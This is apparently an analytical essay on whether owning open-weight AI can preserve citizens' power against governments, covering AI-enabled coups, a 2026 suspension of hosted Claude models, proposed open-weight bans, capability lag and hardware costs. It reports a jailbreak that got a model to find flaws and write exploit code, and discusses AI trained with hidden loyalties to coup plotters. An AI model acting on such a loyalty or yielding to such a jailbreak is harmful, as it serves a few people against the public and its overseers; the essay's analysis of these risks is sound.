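If rulers are restrained mainly by needing people's cooperation, AI threatens that restraint. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the fact that even dictators need people to drive the tanks, process the arrests and keep the electricity on, any of whom can refuse, work slowly or warn a journalist.

AI systems must first take over enough of this work that the people who used to do it are no longer needed. The systems must also obey the person attempting the coup instead of the law or the institution they belong to. A head of state might openly insist that military AI follow his orders, perhaps during an emergency. A developer might build in a hidden loyalty. Or a few people might have sole use of a model so much better at strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else could match them.

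A seizure of power could take several forms. Autonomous weapons could surround a parliament, as soldiers now do in coups. A company or faction could use AI to design and build new weapons, which would give it an army without having to win over the existing one. Or an elected leader could dismantle democracy gradually by replacing independent-minded officials with AI that drafts whatever he asks for. This last route needs the least new technology, because software can already do much of an official's desk work, while no army can yet replace its infantry with machines.

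A plot also becomes easier to hide when it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that they tend to join whichever side they expect to win.

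Soldiers' refusal to obey is a less reliable check than the theory of AI-enabled coups might suggest. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than those with professional ones. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts helped save Charles de Gaulle's government in the early 1960s by refusing to obey rebel officers, but this appears to have been an exception. Ordinary soldiers find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and the attitudes of officers probably matter more. AI would therefore remove a check that has often failed. But even when this check fails, it fails visibly, and the plotters take some risk because they can't know beforehand which orders their troops will obey.

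AI systems might also refuse orders. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and such refusals could be more dependable than a frightened conscript's. But they would last only until someone trained them away, and open weights make that easier. The provider of a hosted model can object to a government's use of it or withdraw the service, whereas a government running a downloaded model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, without involving a provider. Access to downloaded weights can't be revoked, which protects a dissident's use of a model from her government but also protects a government's use from a company that objects to it.

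### When rulers no longer need workers

Rulers need workers as well as soldiers. In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that democracy was rare for most of recorded history and became common only in the last two centuries, alongside industrialisation. If conditions created by industry made democracy possible, a change in those conditions, such as widespread automation, could end it. Workers would no longer be able to halt an economy by striking, and automated police could put down their protests more cheaply. Garfinkel treats this as a serious possibility, not a settled prediction, because historians still disagree about why democracy spread.

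Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the economic argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments with plenty of oil neglect their people because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that taxes workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Drago and Laine expect AI to do to every country what oil has done to some, as companies and states come to earn their money from machines.

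They don't think this is inevitable. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy. They want people to prevent AI disasters by technical means (so that governments have less excuse to centralise control), to spread AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the change arrives.

The resource curse is in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them authoritarian. Institutions can evidently also preserve people's influence after their labour has lost its value. Most pensioners have stopped working, but in many democracies they are among the groups politicians are most afraid to offend, because they vote. Nobody knows whether this would still hold if almost everyone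 were in the pensioners' position and the people running the state could also do without human police.

Owning a capable model might help every worker earn a living. A carpenter or accountant with a good AI can take on work that used to need a firm, which is part of what Drago and Laine hope for. But owning a model wouldn't replace the power to strike. A strike hurts because the employer can't easily get somebody else to do the work. Open weights are useful to the public because they are so easy to copy, but this also means nobody can bargain by switching off their own copy when everyone else has the same model. Owning a scarce input, such as chips, land, electricity or shares in the companies, would give people more to bargain with.

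### What happened with the internet

People hoped radio would promote understanding between nations, but Orwell remarked that it had become a means of insulating them from one another. The internet is a better comparison with AI because both citizens and governments have used it, and researchers have had time to study the results.

In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann compared the spread of internet access with changes in political institutions in authoritarian countries over roughly the first two decades of the web. Regimes that tightly controlled public debate were, if anything, more likely to expand the internet, which suggests that they didn't see it as much of a danger. Rød and Weidmann found no evidence that its spread moved countries towards democracy. However, their national figures don't capture local events, such as a protest that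 succeeded in one city, and they come from a period when many people in poor countries still had no internet access.

Social media did help people organise in Russia. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the protests of 2011 by comparing cities where the social network VK had spread more or less widely, partly because of where its founder's fellow students happened to come from. Where VK was 10% more widespread, a protest was 4.6% more likely and about 19% more people took part. The protests failed to remove the government, which shows that a larger crowd isn't enough if the police stay loyal. Within a few years, VK's founder had lost control of the company to owners friendly to the Kremlin, which an advocate of open weights could fairly take as a warning about relying on hosted services.

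Chenoweth thinks digital organising may be one reason for the recent decline in successful campaigns. It lets people gather a crowd quickly without first building an organisation that can keep going after arrests or plan a strike. Governments have also learned to use the same networks for surveillance and propaganda.

The most relevant study of AI so far is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of nearly three million government contracts, and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, they relied on the fact that people are more likely to protest in good weather. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that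 won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers, so government spending on suppressing protest helped to pay for better AI.

The cameras may not be the only reason protests fell, because worried officials may have tightened other kinds of policing too. The study also covers one unusually well-organised state, and fewer protests don't prove that the government would otherwise have been in danger. But it does show an advantage that private ownership of AI can't cancel. Facial recognition is powerful for the police because they have the cameras, the identity photographs and the power to arrest, all of which a protester who downloads an equally good model lacks.

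### What privately held AI could restore

A private model would probably help most with organising of the kind Gladstein's dissident does. If Stephan and Chenoweth are right about loyalty shifts, this help would be most valuable for attracting a crowd so broad that police officers recognise their own relatives in it. The model can't hide protesters' faces from cameras or give people the courage to turn up.

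Open-weight AI could also help with investigations, since a newspaper can use it to search leaked documents in private. But the newspaper still depends on officials to leak them, and as governments automate officials' work, fewer officials remain who might have second thoughts. An AI built to alert an independent body, as Forethought proposes, might partly replace these leakers, but the government would have to agree to install it.

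A good AI lawyer could let people challenge evictions, detentions and rigged tenders that they could not otherwise afford to fight. This matters even in fairly authoritarian countries, where judges often have some freedom in cases that don't threaten the regime. But winning a case achieves little if officials ignore the ruling.

Private models could also help people secure their own computers. Election offices, unions, opposition parties and small newspapers are easy targets for a state's hackers, and most can't hire security specialists. An AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in their software would let them keep working. If widely available models help attackers more than they help these defenders, however, the harm could outweigh this benefit.

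A hosted model would do most of these jobs as well as one the citizen owns, as long as the government doesn't interfere with the provider. A tenant fighting an eviction in a functioning democracy therefore gains only a little from owning the model.

Soldiers could check a ruler by refusing orders, and workers by withholding their labour, because the ruler needed particular people to do particular things. A downloaded model can't restore that power to people whom machines have replaced. If those checks disappear, the substitutes would have to be inside the state and the companies that supply it: laws on who may command military AI, systems that need authorisation from several people who answer to different institutions, and people kept in posts where their refusal would stop an action. Citizens can use private AI to campaign for such rules and to find out when officials break them. They have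 the best chance of winning these rules while governments still depend on human soldiers and officials.

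## Whether access to AI can be withdrawn

Citizens who want AI to help them catch officials breaking the rules need it to keep working even when those officials want it to stop. Advocates of ownership say that people can count on this only if they have their own copy of a model. Events in 2026 tested this claim fairly directly for hosted models and less completely for downloaded ones.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

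On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including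 Americans. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m.

Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough anyway, because many companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which a foreign employee may use without opening an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients about this and called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

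The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it and had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

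Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside security specialists also asked the government to reverse the order, in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not uniquely good at it.

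Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series, was one of the models that passed Anthropic's test. If the test was sound, the order took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people while anyone with a copy of Kimi kept the ability that had alarmed the government.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, less than three weeks after it was withdrawn.

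When the public regained access, the product had changed slightly. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and users had no part in negotiating any of these changes.

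### Whether anyone could appeal

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce sends these fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to.

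It isn't clear that the order was lawful. Part of the authority Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model is an export at all. A company can "export" technology to a foreigner inside the United States only by releasing the technology to them. Users of a hosted model see its answers but not its weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay predicts that the department will argue that a rival can collect enough answers to distil the model. It argues that this is unconvincing, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version a computer runs, and giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an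 export under the rules.

Anthropic could apply for licences, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, though judges can still hear claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge on 23 June to set the order aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

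Kessler seemed to see the episode as a useful precedent. The administration's testing scheme for new models is voluntary, but he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also pressured OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

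This is good evidence that a government can remove a hosted model within hours without disclosing its reasons, but weaker evidence that citizens need to own a model. Anthropic's other models still worked, as did its competitors', so most users could switch. Some observers suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but there is no sign that they wanted to silence its users. If they had, a few more letters would have been enough, because so few companies host frontier models.

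People outside the United States have more reason to worry because the order was aimed at them. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its next model as carrying no risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended that customers worldwide turn to open-weight models, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

### The Pentagon dispute and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad because it had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The Department of War wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in early March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk". The armed forces had to stop using Claude, and contractors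 could not use it for government work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court and on 17 April also asked the department to withdraw it. By June the dispute was before the federal appeals court in Washington, where the company argued that the case was ready for a decision, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026).

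Dean Ball said in his March conversation with Interconnects that officials had threatened a much broader restriction, which would bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Nvidia then couldn't sell it chips, and Amazon couldn't rent it computers. Ball thought the government had no such power. If it did, it could take Claude away from the public without giving an order about who may use it.

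Advocates of open weights can point to the government's behavior in this dispute. But in the same dispute Anthropic, as the provider, objected to mass surveillance, which it could do only because the department needed a contract with it.

A company can also withhold a model without government involvement. In April, Anthropic judged its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and offered it only to the selected partners already mentioned. No one lost access to a model they had been using, but people outside that group could not demand access to this one.

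| | Supply chain designation, March 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Department of War | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary |
| Authority | Powers over military suppliers | A company's freedom to choose its customers | Export-control law, on a disputed reading |
| Who went without | The armed forces, and contractors on government work | Everyone except the selected partners | Every customer |
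| Appeal | A federal appeals court | None | Licence applications to Commerce; a customer's lawsuit, later dropped |

Better law could make hosted access more secure. Amodei himself thinks the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who quotes him, calls the June letter "standardless". Congress could require officials to publish their reasons and show a judge their evidence, and could make an order lapse after a few days unless the judge agreed. Such a law would have helped Fable 5's users a lot. It would help less if a government cut people off the week before an election or ignored the judge.

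### What a ban on open weights could reach

A letter could not have switched off a model running on people's own computers. A government that wants to stop people using such a model has to intervene elsewhere. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines whether a ban on open-weight models could work. A ban would probably stop most users, but perhaps not the ones a government most wants to stop.

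In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face, and many run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A commentary in Tech Policy Press points out that American law applies to all of these companies. The commentary compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which can make the public safer even though some criminals keep their guns.

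If Congress outlawed Kimi K3, Hugging Face would take down the file and American cloud companies would stop running it. A bank's lawyers would insist on deleting its copies, and a newspaper's or a university's probably would too. Someone with a powerful enough computer at home could keep using the model and pass the file to friends. The ban would therefore work better against institutions that operate openly and obey the law, including many of those best placed to hold a government to account, than against criminals or dissidents who are already breaking the law. Even those people would lose access to rented computers and be limited to what their own machines could run.

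Legislators would also have to decide what counts as the same model. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat a version improved by an American start-up, or a descendant hosted in Europe. If a little fine-tuning made a model legal, the ban would be easy to evade. If it didn't, companies might not know whether a product they had bought was illegal.

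Officials may be able to stop companies from using a model without banning it. The Stack reported that an OpenAI executive suggested the government could "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). If regulators hinted that using a Chinese model might be risky, cautious companies would drop it, and there would be no clear prohibition to challenge in court.

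The US government came fairly close to acting in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of making Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions for companies that misused the technique, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist. But the industry objected loudly, and by mid-October the government had imposed no blanket restriction.

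The Atlantic Council compares the July proposals to campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in an outright ban. Open models had a similar advantage in that many businesses already relied on them. Nearly half the founders who answered a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator were using open-weight models in their products. But those businesses wanted cheap AI, and they might fight less hard for a model the government disliked because protesters were using it.

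### Laws that protect possession

Some American states have begun to protect access to computing by law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, covers people's freedom to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict that freedom only for a compelling reason, and the restriction must be necessary and narrowly drawn. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit speech because of its content, and governments often fail it.

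The act does protect people against the Montana legislature, but it would not have affected the events of 2026. A state law can't override a valid federal one, so a Montanan would have to obey a federal ban on Kimi K3. The act doesn't oblige Anthropic to serve anyone or Moonshot to publish anything. Because it covers only lawful purposes, people could still argue about whether it protects a use that another law forbids.

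The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, binds the federal government. The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

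It is harder to say that about a model's weights, because no one can read billions of numbers and learn what their author thinks. But researchers do publish weights for other researchers to study. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

Even a victory in court would have limits. The government can still restrict speech if it has a strong enough reason, and a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus would give it one. The ruling would protect a developer who wants to publish a model, but it would not give the public any right to a model that its developer keeps secret.

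Existing export rules may protect downloaded models better than the Constitution does, because they exempt published software that is widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable 5, but the exemption is a much more natural fit for a file that anyone can download. But a regulator wrote the exemption and could rewrite it.

### A copy, the means to run it, and the next model

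A citizen who wants AI that no government can take away needs three things, and they aren't equally secure.

Access to AI is hardest to withdraw when someone already has a copy of the model. The copy doesn't get worse, but it falls further behind newer models each month.

Access to the hardware needed to run a model is less secure. A small model needs only a home computer, which a government would have to confiscate house by house. A large one needs expensive chips or a cloud account, and governments already control both. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that sell substantial computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies, not private citizens, but it shows that a government can restrict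 what people do with chips in other countries, including chips they only rent.

The next model is the easiest to withhold, because somebody has to train it and choose to publish it. Chinese developers had been using foreign data centres to get access to Nvidia chips that they couldn't import into China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access completely. This is the forecast of a company that dislikes the rule, so the real delay may be shorter. But any delay would also affect the people who rely on Moonshot's open-weight models, which are among the best.

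China's government could also stop the supply of open-weight models. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits that would include them. The draft it published in October is milder, exempting technology that is already public and offering simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials could still refuse a licence. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees another kind of dependence, in which Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks.

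American developers are no more dependable, because they release open models only when it suits them. The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give the public a better claim to the next model than a company's goodwill does. But Congress could repeal the arrangement, and a government that didn't want citizens to have strong AI of their own could pressure the evaluators.

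## How much AI capability citizens can run themselves

A government can't easily take away a model that runs on a citizen's own computer, but that model may be much weaker than the one the government uses. Few people have the hardware to run the best open-weight models, which are themselves some months behind the best hosted models. Even if a citizen and a government have the same model, the government can run far more copies of it.

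### How far behind open-weight models are

The *capability lag* is the time between a hosted model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. To measure it, researchers give both kinds of model the same tests, called *benchmarks*, and combine each model's results into one score. Then they look up when a hosted model first scored as high as the open one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was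 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 130 days (DeepSeek's R1) behind when they were released.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Open models were also 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, more than the four-month lag would suggest.

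The two figures can differ because the frontier rises in steps. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 152. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier, so a difference of two points can add three months to the lag. The scores aren't that precise either. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi.

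The US government's estimates of the lag are higher. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimated ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a method from school examinations that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Its scores imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that DeepSeek's model gets right half the time. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

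In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the lag at about six months and thought it had been that long for several years. His estimate is higher than Epoch's figures and most of Raschka's, but in line with CAISI's.

### Why benchmarks flatter open models

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, rather than the eight months CAISI found. But a developer can choose which benchmarks to report. Questions from public benchmarks also get into training data, so a model may have memorized some of the answers. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some it had never published.

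The measured gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test can't reveal much of a gap when both models get nearly everything right. On a public collection of software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%.

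*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern as CAISI. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The second source is useful because CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts exports to China, and readers may suspect it of wanting Chinese models to look weak.

Real work also takes longer than benchmark tasks, and often has no answer key. A Mozilla report, described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, found that open models nearly matched closed ones in coding, general knowledge and following instructions. Closed models were still ahead in reasoning, finding information in long documents and completing complex tasks on their own, all of which a newspaper needs when investigating a large leak.

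The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. He notes that Moonshot ran all the benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually meant generating far more text than its American rivals did on similar tests. His best guess was that the model was six months behind.

The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Semafor had reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking (*Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

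The gap between open and hosted models may be widening. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the best open models 54 points and the best hosted model 60. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, which may explain part of the increase. Tom's Hardware says the lag could reach nine months if American chip rules and measures against distillation hold Chinese developers back. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the gap may also widen because hosted providers can train their models on user feedback.

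### What it costs to run a large model

All these lags are for the best open models, which hardly anyone can run at home. A computer needs enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called *quantisation*, saves memory but can make the model worse. The loss at 8 bits seems to be small. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights and reproduced its developer's reported scores on two benchmarks.

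At 4 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, needs about 60 gigabytes of memory. It fits on one 80-gigabyte *accelerator*, a chip made for AI data centres. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, so at 4 bits per weight it needs about 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 such accelerators.

The real file is somewhat bigger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives its size as about 1,560 gigabytes. That is nearly 4.5 bits per weight, because the format stores scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers. The file alone would fill 20 accelerators, and the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more accelerators. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300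 chips, each of which has much more memory.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table assumes an 80-gigabyte accelerator costs $30,000. It also assumes the first three buyers keep about a quarter of the memory free for the text.

| Buyer | Hardware | Approximate cost of the chips | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | One gaming card with 32 gigabytes | $2,500 | About 50 billion weights |
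| Newspaper | One accelerator | $30,000 | About 120 billion weights |
| National union | Eight accelerators | $240,000 | About 1 trillion weights |
| City | 20 to 64 accelerators | $600,000 to $1.9 million | Kimi K3, with little room to spare at the lower figure |

The buyers would also have to pay for servers, networking and someone to maintain them. Electricity is a smaller expense. If each accelerator and its cooling together use a kilowatt, running 20 for a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $26,000.

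A large union could pay for a machine with eight accelerators out of its members' dues. A big national newspaper could afford the same machine, but a struggling local paper might not be able to afford even one accelerator. A big city could afford to run Kimi K3, but residents also need to check the city government's power, and the city might not lend its machine to people investigating the mayor.

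Renting is much cheaper for occasional jobs. According to CAISI, DeepSeek charges $1.74 to read a million *tokens*, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Reading a million leaked pages of 700 tokens each would therefore cost about $1,200. But a newspaper that wants to protect its source may not want to send the pages to DeepSeek or anyone else. If its own accelerator can read 2,000 tokens a second, the newspaper can do the job privately in about four days, provided a 120-billion-weight model is good enough to recognise what matters.

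### What runs on a laptop or a phone

Open models that can run on household hardware lag further behind. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's figures, reported that as of September the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a top gaming graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks.

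Newer scores fit that estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an open model with 35 billion weights, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level ten months earlier. Stored at 4 bits each, the open model's weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, so they fit on a gaming graphics card or a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Since this quantisation may lower the score a little, a year is a reasonable guess for how far models run at home lag behind leading ones.

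A model that fits into memory may still be too slow to use. To write each token, the computer has to read from memory all the weights that token uses. The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for any one token, or 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second could write at most 100 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. If the model used all its weights every time, the limit would be fewer than nine tokens a second. Using only some of the weights for each token is one reason home computers have become much more useful for AI.

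An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 24 billion weights at 4 bits each, and one with 32 gigabytes can hold about 48 billion, with a quarter of the memory left free. High-end laptops with 128 gigabytes can hold gpt-oss-120b with room to spare, but they cost several thousand dollars. That model, released in August 2025, scored about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

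Phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor, writes that Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, the best-known model of two years earlier. He bases the comparison on HumanEval, an old test of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence that the phone model matches GPT-4o at other tasks. An activist with only a phone can probably use the model to translate a leaflet or draft a letter, but it probably can't plan a campaign by itself.

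### Identical weights and unequal compute

Even if every household could run Kimi K3, households wouldn't have the same power as the organisations they are meant to check. Someone with more compute can run more copies of the model at once, let each one work longer, and give it better tools, such as a private search index or software for testing its answers.

CAISI gives every model in a test the same token budget. This makes the comparison fair, but in a real contest one side may have much more compute than another. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a hidden payment in a set of accounts, and the payment is easy to confirm once found. If attempts are independent, ten of them have a 40% chance of finding it, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a party with a hundred times the compute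 can look far more capable while using the same model.

Anthropic spends far more on compute than citizens can. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is about $75,000 a minute, enough to buy the chips for the city's smallest Kimi K3 machine every eight minutes, or the household's gaming card every two seconds. Anthropic couldn't use all its compute against one opponent without closing its business, because it needs that compute to train models and serve customers, but one per cent of it would still be far more than any newspaper has.

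Together, a million citizens' gaming cards would be worth about $2.5 billion, which is what Anthropic spends in 23 days. But ordinary home internet connections are too slow for the cards to work efficiently as one data centre. Their owners could each run a small job, such as searching a few files, but they couldn't train the next frontier model.

An association can afford more computing power by pooling its members' money. Ten thousand members who pay $24 each could buy the union's eight accelerators, and a federation of such associations could share a larger machine. Members would need to decide who gets to use the shared hardware, and a court or the police would know where to find it. Public computing facilities might offer associations more capacity, but the associations would then depend on whoever runs those facilities.

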